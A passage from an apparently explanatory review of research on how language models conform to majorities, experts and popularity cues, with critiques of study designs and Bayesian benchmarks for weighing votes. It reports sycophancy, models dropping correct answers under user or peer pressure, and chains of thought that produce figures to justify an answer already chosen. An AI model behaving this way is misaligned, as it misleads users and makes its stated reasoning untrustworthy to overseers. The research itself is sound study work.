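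A better control would name the wrong option without attributing it to anyone. A model's tendency to agree with what a user says is usually called *sycophancy*. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), an experiment on models that process images as well as text, plain statements produced more sycophancy than any other kind of pressure. Much of the effect of a sentence that mentions a majority may therefore come from the assertion it contains.

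Lucky guesses can inflate NC-MCAR as well. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how steady GPT-5.4's answers were before applying pressure. They asked it each question 50 times, and its answers varied on nearly half of the MMLU-Pro business questions. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. GPT-5.4 switched to it on 29.9% of the questions with varied answers and on 13.9% of those with identical answers. These rates include questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, and the pressure came from one user, so they don't carry over directly to majority cues. Still, the results suggest that unsteady answers inflate a conformity rate without explaining all of it.

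It is also unclear how many questions the NC-MCAR figures rest on, because the published confidence intervals are wider than expected. Claude's 12.9% has a 95% interval from 9.3% to 17.8%. Claude answered 48% of the 5,000 questions correctly under the neutral prompt, which would be 2,400, and a sample of that size should give an interval about a third as wide. The published interval fits about 240 questions, and the other models show the same mismatch. Ravikiran and Vohra do not report the exact counts, so the reason is unclear. The gap between the expert and the majority is large enough to hold at either sample size, but many of the smaller differences in the table would not hold at the smaller one.

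### A hundred replies to each question

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou avoided the problem of single replies by repeating each question. Their measure is the *conformity shift*, the change in how often the model chooses the group's word:

Δₙ = kₙ / Nₙ − k₀ / N₀

N₀ is the number of valid replies without a group, and k₀ is the number of those that give the word the group later chooses. Nₙ and kₙ are the same counts when the prompt lists n other participants. If a model answers "calm" in 20 of 100 replies without a group and in 65 of 100 with a group that chose "calm", the shift is 45 percentage points.

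The group's word was either one the model had used in at least 5% of its free answers, or one it had not produced in 100 attempts. Another model generated the unused words at three distances in meaning from the tested model's favourite. A *near* word keeps most of the sentence's meaning, a *medium* word keeps part of it, and a *far* word gives the sentence a very different meaning. For a soup that GPT-6 Sol described as "delicious", these words were "appetizing", "pleasant" and "disgusting".

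| Word chosen by the group | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a reliable increase |
|---|---|---|
| Already among the model's own answers | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Near | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Medium | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Far | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

The last column counts questions on which the group's word became reliably more common at one or more group sizes. Within the same model and sentence, words the model already used had consistently larger shifts than near words. The difference between near and medium words could be due to chance.

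The averages hide large differences between questions. GPT-6 Sol called an unvisited gallery "empty" and never changed this to "bare", even when ten participants disagreed. When describing how the student Daniel felt at his new school, Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose "disconnection" over "isolation" without a group, but always did once five participants had chosen it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes became less likely to choose the group's word. Without a group, it described the gallery as "deserted" in 43 of 100 replies, compared with about 6 after two participants had chosen that word and about 2 after five had.

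A model that already chooses the group's word 40% of the time can shift by at most 60 points, so the average shift understates the effect on questions where the model was undecided. The measure also has a small bias in the other direction, because the group always chooses whichever word was less common in the first 100 replies. If the model has no preference, that word's share of those replies will be about 46% by chance, and its share of a fresh set of 100 will be about 50% on average. This looks like a four-point shift even if the group has no effect, but it is too small to explain the main results.

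### What each method misses

A single reply can hide how much other participants' choices affect a model. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone about the destruction of a rainforest, it always preferred "wanton" to "indiscriminate". It chose "indiscriminate" 5% of the time after one participant had chosen that word, 64% after two, 49% after five and 29% after ten. An experiment that recorded only the most common answer would find no effect with one participant, a complete reversal with two, and no effect again with ten. Repeated sampling shows that every group changed the model's answers and that the largest group did not have the most influence.

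Repeated sampling also measures the noise on each question, since the replies given without a stated majority show how much the model's answers vary anyway. But because they sampled so many replies per question, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou could test only ten sentences, all of one narrow type. Their averages are a poor guide to how often a majority would change an answer in a medical exam or a logic puzzle, whereas Ravikiran and Vohra's questions cover many subjects.

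The most important difference is whether following the group leads to a mistake. Each switch that NC-MCAR counts lowers accuracy, while most switches in the fill-in-the-blank test have almost no effect on it. The 49 points are therefore compatible with the much lower 12.5% in the audit. A model may reasonably use other people's choices to settle a matter of taste and still ignore them when they contradict a fact it has learned.

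Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that shifts towards words the model already used resemble informational influence, while shifts towards words it had never produced are closer to normative influence. The results don't support this distinction very well. GPT-6 Sol never wrote "bashful" in its 100 free answers, yet it picked the word in 13% of replies once it was listed as an option. A word can be acceptable to a model that never produces it unprompted, so a shift towards that word doesn't show that the model is going along with an answer it would otherwise reject.

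Neither method measures how strongly a cue influences a choice compared with other reasons for choosing something. Shopping experiments can express that comparison as a price (see "Famous names and best-selling products").

### Experts, friends and other models

The audit's expert cue set one expert against an unspecified majority, so the source and the number of people changed together. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the two separately in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, all well behind today's strongest models, on 300 yes-or-no questions each from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgement). The prompt stated that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time, whatever the source.

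Their measure, *harmful conformity*, is how often the model gives the group's answer when the group is wrong. Like the raw adoption rate, it includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and when there are only two options, every error matches the wrong group's answer. The last column of the table therefore shows the range of the models' error rates with no group, from the most accurate model to the least.

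| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other language models | Errors with no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On BoolQ, nine other models raised the error rate by about five points, compared with about 25 for nine experts. Friends had nearly the same effect as other models. So a unanimous group of nine without special knowledge had little influence on this task, which fits the low rates for "most people" in the audit. Larger groups had more influence, but the group's label mattered more than its size.

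Bajaj and Tiganj also showed each model conflicting answers from one person and one other language model. The models changed their original answer in only 4 to 13% of trials. When they changed it and the person was an expert, they switched to the expert's answer in 91% of cases on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the person was a friend, they chose the other language model's answer more often than the friend's on all three datasets.

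For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, the researchers could also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and they report the change in the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97 towards their answer, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2,900. Nine wrong friends shifted them by 2.31, which multiplies the odds by about ten. If the odds against the wrong answer start at 1,000 to 1, the friends reduce them to about 100 to 1 and the model's reply stays the same, while the experts make the wrong answer more likely than the right one and the reply changes.

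Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, used the same kind of measurement to test how an endorser's level of expertise affects eleven open-weight models. On medical exam questions, a first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by about 2 percentage points. Endorsement by a board-certified physician lowered it by 36 points. The model's probabilities also became more concentrated on a single option, so it was more confident even though it was wrong more often.

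One of their results shows why a filler control matters. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 29.5% of a set of algebra problems correctly under the neutral prompt, and its accuracy rose by 18.5 points when the prompt included a high-school student's endorsement of a wrong answer. Since a wrong hint should not improve a model's algebra, the extra line probably made the model more inclined to reply with an option letter, which is where the researchers read its probabilities. Without a filler of similar length, they could not separate this effect from the influence of the endorsement.

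### A checklist for measuring the effect

- State which trials count. Report NC-MCAR or a similar rate for answers that were correct without the cue, alongside the switches from one wrong answer to another.
- Keep the question, the options and the named wrong option the same across cues, and vary the order of the options between questions or trials.
- Include three controls: the neutral prompt, a filler sentence, and a sentence that names the wrong option without a source. Report how often each one leads to that option.
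- Sample the neutral prompt repeatedly to find unsteady answers. Even 21 identical replies leave room for another answer with a probability of up to 13%, as Huang and Zhang point out. A cheaper check, used in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), is to keep only questions that the model still answers correctly after the options are swapped.
- Record probabilities or repeated replies as well as the most common answer, and say whether the model could reason first.
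- Test several wordings. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-5 mini changed far more answers when a user stated the opposite opinion than when the user merely questioned its answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse.
- Say whether the group's answer is wrong or merely different, and include trials in which the group is right. Otherwise a model that ignores all outside information gets a perfect score.

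## When following others is sound use of evidence

People who agree are often right, so a model that ignores every majority discards good evidence along with bad. In simple cases, researchers can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much their agreement should count, then compare a model's answers with that benchmark.

### What a vote is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and nothing favours either at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. Several sources each give an answer, and each is right with probability q. If A is true, a source says A with probability q. If B is true, it says A only by mistake, with probability 1 − q. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, every vote for A therefore multiplies the odds of A by q / (1 − q), and every vote for B divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel, which leaves the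 net vote n, the votes for A minus the votes for B:

odds of A = [q / (1 − q)]ⁿ

probability of A = odds / (1 + odds)

A source that is right two thirds of the time doubles the odds that its answer is correct, because 0.667 / 0.333 is 2. One net vote gives odds of 2 to 1, two give 4 to 1 and three give 8 to 1. The table shows the matching probabilities, with two other accuracies for comparison.

| Net votes for A | q = 0.55 | q = 0.667 | q = 0.70 |
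|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

A model rarely starts at even odds, because it usually knows something about the question. If it is 95% sure of A, its odds are 19 to 1 in favor of A. Four independent peers who say B, each right two thirds of the time, reduce those odds to 19 to 16, and a fifth makes B more likely. Seven peers would put the odds at almost 7 to 1 in favor of B, so the model should switch, but a model that started 99.9% sure of A should keep its answer. Most conformity experiments don't specify how accurate the peers are, so a high conformity rate doesn't by itself show poor reasoning.

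"Most people chose B" also omits the margin. If a hundred independent people are each right 55% of the time, the majority's answer is 60% likely to be correct when they split 51–49 and 98% likely when they split 60–40.

With more than two options, even a source that is usually wrong can be useful if its errors are spread across the wrong options. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 20% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random names any particular wrong option about 9% of the time. Its vote therefore raises the odds of the option it names, relative to any other option, by a factor of 2.25. But real errors often concentrate on one tempting option. Many people who don't know the capital of Turkey will say Istanbul, so a large vote for Istanbul is weak evidence. Models are especially vulnerable to such errors because they adopt a source's mistakes more often when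 those mistakes match answers they already treat as plausible (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### When the votes are copies

The formula multiplies the odds once per vote, which is correct only if the sources reached their answers independently. Twenty websites that reprint one news agency's report add almost no evidence to the original. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how language models count duplicated news, mentions the newsroom's two-source rule, under which journalists count independent sources rather than the outlets that published the story.

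Sources can also be partly dependent. If the errors of k sources have a correlation of ρ, the sources are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) takes this formula from earlier work on combining evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, seven sources are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for votes. If seven peers agree and each is right two thirds of the time, the same correlation lowers the probability that they are right from 0.99 to about 0.77.

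People can copy each other even when everyone reasons well. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) explains this with an experiment that Anderson and Holt ran in the 1990s. An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. Urn A holds two white balls and one black, and urn B holds two black and one white. Participants take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from.

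Suppose the first two participants both say A. The third draws a black ball, which favours B, but can infer that both predecessors saw white. That leaves a net vote of one for A, so the third participant should say A despite the black ball. The same holds for everyone after that, so from the third announcement on, the answers give no information about the balls people drew. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If three people have said A and you draw a black ball, the probability of A is 0.67, because the third person would have said A in any case. Counting the third answer as evidence would give A two net votes and a probability of 0.80, which is too high.

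*Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, a study of testimony given in turn, concludes that people consider who spoke first and who has higher status when they judge whether agreement is a cascade. Most of the language models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also seem sensitive to some kinds of dependence between sources. The same study warns that three AI agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply far less independent information than their three messages suggest.

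### One clue and up to three advisers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapted the urn experiment for nine language models, all since replaced by newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical scenario, the model played a clinician deciding between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. It saw one private clue, a symptom, and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, human or AI. The symptom and the colleagues each indicated the right disease 66.7% of the time. Clues and advisers were right 55% of the time in a legal scenario, where the model chose between acquittal and conviction, and 70% of the time in an investment scenario. The models reasoned step by step before giving a decision and a confidence between 50 and 100%.

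The experiment probably never tested a unanimous group of three advisers. Each scenario had 52 trials, which is the number of possible combinations if three advisers never all agree. The listed probabilities also fit this, since the highest value in the medical scenario is 0.89, and a clue with three unanimous advisers would have produced 0.94.

When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it in 85 to 94% of trials with a one-vote lead and in nearly all of the others. The researchers treat this as evidence of informational influence. But when the clue and the advisers are equally accurate, the option with more votes is the more likely one, so a model that counted votes and ignored their accuracy would make the same choices.

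The models' confidence is more informative. With three net votes, it averaged 68% in the legal scenario, 86% in the medical one and 87% in the investment one, compared with benchmarks of 65%, 89% and 93%. A model that only counted votes would have been equally sure in all three, so the models evidently used the stated accuracies, although the prompt had given them these numbers and room to calculate.

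### Whether models overweight their advisers

The researchers then estimated how much each source contributed. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from separate votes adds instead of multiplying, and each vote is worth ln[q / (1 − q)]. A regression assigns a weight to each kind of vote. A weight of 1 matches the benchmark, a weight above 1 means the model overweighted the source, and a weight below 1 means the model underweighted it. The last two columns convert the weights into the accuracies that would justify them.

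| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight of private clue | Weight of human advice | Weight of AI advice | Clue treated as | Advice treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 54% accurate | 58% accurate |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 60% accurate | 61% accurate |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |

The researchers conclude from the legal weights that high uncertainty makes models rely too heavily on the crowd, in a way that resembles normative influence.

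Whether this is right depends partly on what the weights describe. The paper defines the fitted variable as the log-odds that a model chooses the first option, which suggests that the weights describe choices. Weights fitted to choices would be misleading here. A model that nearly always picks the likelier option looks just as decisive at 55% accuracy as at 70%, but each vote is worth less at 55%, so the weight comes out larger. Calculated only from choices in trials with one net vote, the weight per vote would be about 13 in the legal scenario, 4 in the medical one and 2 in the investment one.

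The published weights are far smaller, so the researchers probably fitted them to confidence. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) say they did this in a similar experiment with people, described in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, and Huixin Zhong worked on both studies. The legal weights also predict 69% confidence when the clue and two advisers agree, close to the 68% that the models reported.

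Decisive choices therefore don't explain the 1.55, but confidence ratings have a milder version of the same problem. A model that reports 60% when it should report 55% has given the evidence a weight of 2, while one that reports 75% when it should report 70% has given it a weight of only 1.3. In the legal scenario, average confidence was between one and four points above the benchmark, which sounds much smaller than overweighting by more than half.

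The gap between the weights of private and public evidence is harder to dismiss, because both are measured on the same scale. When the clue and the advice balanced exactly, models leaned towards the advisers in the legal scenario, siding with the clue in 40% of trials. They sided with the clue in 54% of trials in the medical scenario and 61% in the investment one.

Uncertainty may not be the reason, since each accuracy level appears in only one scenario. One legal clue was "presence of circumstantial evidence", which may seem weak next to an experienced lawyer's opinion, whatever percentage the prompt gives it. The medical and investment accuracies differ by barely three points, yet models gave more weight to the advice in one scenario and to the clue in the other. Subject matter seems more likely than uncertainty to explain that difference.

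The setting matters for people as well. When the evidence from the urns and the previous decisions balanced, participants in Schöbel and colleagues' study followed their own ball in 80% of choices. In a second experiment, which kept the same probabilities but used a medical story, participants followed their own clue in 57% of such cases, even when all the other physicians held the same rank. To separate the effect of topic from that of uncertainty, researchers would have to run each of the three scenarios at all three accuracies.

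Two of the paper's broader claims are weaker still. The researchers call the pattern universal because the model-specific term in their regression had no variance. That term only captures whether a model favours the first-listed option, so it can't show that the nine models weighed evidence alike. They also conclude that models heavily underweighted everything in the medical scenario. But with three net votes, the medical weights predict about 79% confidence, while the models reported 86%, close to the benchmark of 89%. The reason for the mismatch is unclear.

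Even when a model does give advice too much weight, that doesn't show that the model is biased toward agreement. It may assume that an experienced lawyer has information that isn't in the prompt, or it may get the arithmetic wrong. The model tested gave human and AI advisers almost the same weight, so there is no sign that it favored agreement with people.

People tend to give their own evidence too much weight relative to other people's. In a medical task, Zhong and colleagues' 60 participants gave their private clue a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, although all three were 66.7% accurate. The researchers define the extra weight on human advice over AI advice as normative influence, though they acknowledge that participants may have doubted that the AI was equally accurate. Schöbel and colleagues also found that people overweight their own evidence. They estimated the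 weights from participants' choices, but used a separate term for how consistently a person picks the likelier option, which keeps decisiveness from inflating the weights.

### Votes that others can see

A cleaner test of normative influence changes the audience while keeping the evidence the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) placed six models in an imaginary meeting of twenty people who had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt told the model which fruit it privately preferred and that every colleague it had asked preferred the other one. In one version everyone would see how the model voted, and in the other the ballot was secret. The conformity rate was the share of all votes that went to the colleagues' fruit, over 120 runs per condition.

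The named ballot raised conformity in four of the six models when each had four colleagues. It hardly affected GPT-5.1, which conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. The review raised conformity in five models, and the prospect of working with the same colleagues again raised it in four. Llama-3.1-70B's conformity couldn't rise any further because it already followed its colleagues every time.

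The models also responded to information. Five of the six conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. But some models also responded to cues that had almost nothing to do with the decision. Bito and colleagues described earlier meetings in which others had repeatedly backed one speaker, then gave a different speaker a shirt of the same colour. Three models became more likely to follow the second speaker, one became less likely, and two never followed either way.

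Having an audience doesn't make a banana more suitable for a room, so the named-ballot result counts as normative influence in the behavioural sense. So does Bellina and colleagues' finding that most models conform more when others will see their answer. Both results are much weaker evidence that models want approval.

Role-play is the most plausible alternative to a social motive. The model has no preference between the fruits until the prompt assigns one, and it then has to vote as an employee whose vote is on record. A model that has learned how people behave in offices can predict that such an employee will go along with colleagues, and write that vote without any concern for its own standing. It would be useful to also ask the same model to predict the employee's vote. If the prediction and the vote always match, the vote adds no evidence of a social motive.

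The design also lacks a version that doesn't mention the ballot. A sentence promising secrecy may prompt the model to vote independently, in which case secrecy lowers conformity and the audience has no effect. Since several of the models ran at temperature 0, their 120 runs mostly repeat the same reply to one question about fruit.

Bito and colleagues also measured how Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues described in the prompt became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, which they take as a hint of separate mechanisms. But one pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. Early layers would probably respond differently to those sentences even if a single mechanism produced all conformity.

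### Corrections and new errors

Most conformity experiments count only the correct answers that a model abandons under a group's influence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) also counted the wrong answers that a model corrects under that influence. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers without explanations, and answered again. A *harmful revision* changes a correct first answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial revision* changes a wrong first answer to the correct one. In some versions of the experiment, one peer had a label such as "team leader" or "senior expert".

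| Peers' answers | Authority label | Harmful revisions, share of correct first answers | Beneficial revisions, share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | None | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Mixed | One peer | 20.6% | 30.4% |
| All wrong | None | 62.9% | – |
| All wrong | One peer | 65.0% | – |
| All correct | None | – | 51.5% |
| All correct | One peer | – | 54.0% |

A unanimous wrong group raised harmful revisions by 47 points compared with mixed peers, while a unanimous correct group raised beneficial revisions by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

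The baseline exaggerates this difference. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already led three votes to one. Mixed peers therefore protected correct answers and corrected some wrong ones, which left less room for a unanimous correct group to help. Without the baseline, the comparison is 63% against 52%.

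The way changes are counted explains part of what remains. A random change of answer is always harmful when the first answer was correct, but seldom beneficial when the first answer was wrong and several options remain. Random changes were common. When all six peers said they were unsure, models still changed 25% of their answers, and Mistral-7B changed 44%.

A fairer comparison uses only questions the model first got wrong. On average across the versions with and without a label, models switched to the correct option 53% of the time when all peers chose it, and to another wrong option 57% of the time when all peers chose that one. So after a mistake, models followed their peers to another wrong answer about as readily as to the right one. Models differed widely, however. When peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B changed nearly all of its answers, right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18%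 of its correct answers and corrected 5% of its wrong ones.

Authority had a small effect, at most five points, when the votes stayed the same. In a further test, the rate at which models moved towards the labelled peers' answer rose by about 30 points as the number of labels increased from one to five. But everyone without a label gave the opposite answer, so each new label also switched one vote to the labelled peers' answer. The majority may therefore have caused much of that increase.

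Whether peers help depends on how often they are right. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly alone and revises at the rates for unlabelled peers in the table, a unanimous correct group raises accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and a unanimous wrong one lowers it by about 38. The model gains overall only if unanimous groups are right at least 65% of the time. If its six peers are also 60% accurate and independent, and each question has two options, a unanimous group is right 92% of the time and the model gains about 16 points. If they are six copies of one system, a unanimous group is right 60% of the time and the model loses about 3 points. The calculation assumes that the peers' errors are unrelated to the model's own, which is optimistic when the peers and the model come from the same family.

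### Telling a heuristic from evidence use

Going with the most votes agrees with the benchmark as long as the sources are independent and equally accurate, so a prompt can distinguish the two only by breaking one of those conditions. Suppose a model has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, and three independent advisers, each right 60% of the time, contradict it. The clue gives odds of 4 to 1 for its answer, and the advisers together give 3.4 to 1 against it, so the model should stick with the clue. A model that counts votes will switch. If the prompt adds that two of the advisers copied the third, their combined odds fall to 1.5 to 1. A model that weighs evidence should then become more confident in the clue, while one that counts votes has no reason to change its answer.

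Models differ in how they use an adviser's stated accuracy. In Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, Gemma-4-31B took account of it, while Qwen3-32B hardly did. A model can also pass one test and fail another, for example by using stated accuracy correctly but counting copied reports as new evidence.

Normative influence needs a separate test, such as comparing named and secret ballots. The test should preferably use questions with a correct answer, so that agreeing with others can mean answering incorrectly.

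## Famous names and best-selling products

Popularity can influence an answer even when the prompt doesn't mention what anyone else answered. A model may say that the Danube is longer than another river because the Danube appears more often in its training text, or recommend a kettle because its description calls it a best-seller. Researchers can add or delete the best-seller label, but they can't remove the Danube's fame, so they have to compare questions where fame points to the wrong answer with questions where it points to the right one.

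### Which river is longer

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open-weight models to compare pairs such as the Danube and the Nile. The questions covered ten quantities, including river length, city population, stadium capacity, atomic number and the hotness of chilli peppers. Half asked for the larger and half for the smaller, and the models had to reply with just a name. The models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so all are far weaker than today's best.

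The researchers also asked each model for the underlying numbers, such as the length of each river in kilometres. This gave them two answers to every comparison, the one the model stated and the one its figures implied.

Across the ten quantities, ranking the two entities by the model's own numbers gave the right answer more often than asking the model to compare them directly. On direct comparisons, the smallest models did little better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced numbers that ranked the pairs better than those of much larger models, yet their direct comparisons were worse, which missing knowledge can't explain. The method slightly overstates the accuracy of the numbers, because when a reply contained several figures, the researchers used the one closest to the truth.

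### Separating fame from size

Famous things are often large. Many people know Mount Everest because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks Everest may be using its height or its fame. Lehmann and colleagues therefore recorded four features of every comparison, each of which either points to the right answer or doesn't:

- Popularity, measured by a ranking based on page views: is the larger entity also the more popular one?
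- Order of mention: does the larger entity come first in the question?
- Word association: is the larger entity's name closer in typical usage to words such as "longest" than the other name is? The researchers measured this with word embeddings, which give similar numerical codes to words that occur in similar contexts.
- The model's own numbers: do they put the two entities in the right order?

Four yes-or-no features have sixteen possible combinations. For each wording of the question, the researchers counted the comparisons with the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the others. In the resulting set, the more famous entity is the larger one exactly half the time, whatever the other three features are. So if a model is more accurate when the more famous entity is the larger one, the other three features can't be the reason.

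The researchers express the effect of each feature as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

Suppose a model answers 1,000 comparisons from the balanced set. It gets 330 of 500 (66%) right when the larger entity is the more famous one, and 275 of 500 (55%) right when it is the less famous one, so the risk ratio is 1.2. The model picks the more famous entity as the larger in the first group's 330 correct answers and the second group's 225 errors, which is 555 of the 1,000 comparisons. A risk ratio of 1.2 can therefore come from a fairly small tilt, with the model picking the more famous entity about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

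| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Order of mention | the strongest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| The model's own numbers | rises with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

Popularity had a small effect in models of every size. The order in which the rivers were mentioned had a larger effect, although it has nothing to do with their length. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than the model's own numbers. Some models favour the first name and others the second, so the ratio for order compares each model's preferred position with the other one.

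The ratios are less suitable for comparing models, because they depend on how accurate a model is when the feature misleads it. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.25 if the model starts at 40%, but 1.125 if it starts at 80%.

The balanced set also doesn't control for the gap between the two values in each pair. If famous entities are generally larger, pairs in which the famous entity is larger may have wider gaps, which make the questions easier. Part of the popularity effect could then come from easier questions. Lehmann and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would need only a modest link to both the cue and the answers, with a risk ratio of 1.6 or less, to account for the effects of popularity and word association. It would need stronger links to account for the effects of order in small models and of the numbers in large ones.

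### When a model uses its own numbers

A simple statistical model using popularity, order and word association predicted between 59% and 70% of each language model's choices. For the smallest language models, it predicted choices better than their own numbers did.

The most informative comparisons are those where the three cues point to one entity and the model's numbers point to the other, because the choice then shows which the model followed. Lehmann and colleagues compared the questions on which a model followed its numbers with those on which it followed the cues.

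When the 32-billion-parameter models followed their numerical estimates, those estimates were usually further apart, closer to the truth and steadier under rewording than when the models did not follow them. The gap between the estimates was larger by about 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 in models with about a billion parameters. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not use their estimates more when the estimates were more reliable. The largest models' selective use of their estimates explains how a larger model can give better answers without having better estimates.

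Of the popularity findings, this finding is closest to the selective thinking that theories of persuasion describe in people. Lehmann and colleagues see it as a sign that larger models choose between two strategies and perhaps have some awareness of what they know.

A simpler mechanism would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always adds a small bonus for fame to a rough estimate of each river's length. The estimate determines the answer when the lengths differ greatly, but the bonus can determine it when they are nearly equal or the estimate is vague. This model would seem to switch between knowledge and fame even though it did the same thing every time. The models answered without written reasoning, so there is also no sign that they thought longer about some questions than others. The result shows that the larger models' answers depend more on good information when they have it,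 but not that the models choose when to rely on it.

### What reasoning changed

The researchers repeated the test with three Qwen3 models, this time letting them write up to 1,024 tokens, counting both the reasoning and the answer. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and answers agreed with the model's own numbers more often by almost the same amount. In the balanced set, the effect of popularity became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but hardly changed in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Order of mention still had a strong effect on the smallest model as well. ("Whether reasoning before answering removes the effect" covers reasoning more generally.)

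The models' answers didn't match their numbers nearly every time, as they should have if the models had simply recalled two numbers and compared them. One reason is that a model may recall different numbers when it reasons. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and the Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it had to say which was lower, it recalled about 1,482 and 1,547 metres in its reasoning and correctly chose Mount Davis (the real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres). The researchers' measure counts this answer as inconsistent with the model's numbers, although it agrees with the numbers in the reasoning, so the measure understates how often the models compared numbers when they reasoned.

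In many of the chains of thought that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures that supported it. So a chain of thought full of numbers doesn't prove that the model based its answer on them.

### Where a sense of fame comes from

Page views measure how many people look something up, but a model learns from how often and in what way people write about it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares models' own judgements of popularity with page views and with exposure in the training text. The study used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B because their developers publish the full training text, which has 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

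The researchers counted how often each name in a large random sample of people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in that text. For each of these five types, they kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 rarest names, 2,000 in total. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular, three times per pair, and used the majority answers to rank the names. The table shows how closely this ranking, and a ranking by Wikipedia page views, matched the counts.

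| Rank correlation with counts in the training text | All names | Rarest names | Most frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Judgements of OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Judgements of OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations for all names are inflated because the sample contains only very common and very rare names. A ranking that separated the two groups but ordered the names randomly within each would already score 0.75. The other two columns are more informative. Within each group, both models' judgements matched the counts moderately well, and better than page views did.

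Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow page views. The published correlations don't quite show this, because none of them compares the judgements with page views. They show only that, within each group, the judgements match name counts in the training text better than page views do. The correlations also don't show that frequency causes the judgements, since a model might learn that a person is famous from a single article that says so, and famous people tend to appear in many articles anyway. To separate frequency from content, researchers would have to train models on texts in which they had changed how often a name occurs.

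Still, training frequency is the most plausible source of the cue that Lehmann and colleagues studied. They used page views as a rough measure of it, and a rough measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The link between their study and the OLMo study is an inference, because the OLMo models judged which name was more popular, not which river was longer.

### Whether fame is a good guide to size

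A model with no other information about two countries should pick the more famous one as the more populous. Before Lehmann and colleagues balanced their pairs, this rule would have been right for 68% of them. It is less accurate for most other quantities, and for chemical elements it is worse than chance.

| Quantity | How often the more popular entity is the larger |
|---|---|
| Atomic number of elements | 24% |
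| Height of buildings | 50% |
| Height of mountains | 56% |
| Social media followers of people | 58% |
| Length of rivers, hotness of peppers, students at universities | 61% |
| Population of cities | 63% |
| Capacity of stadiums | 65% |
| Population of countries | 68% |

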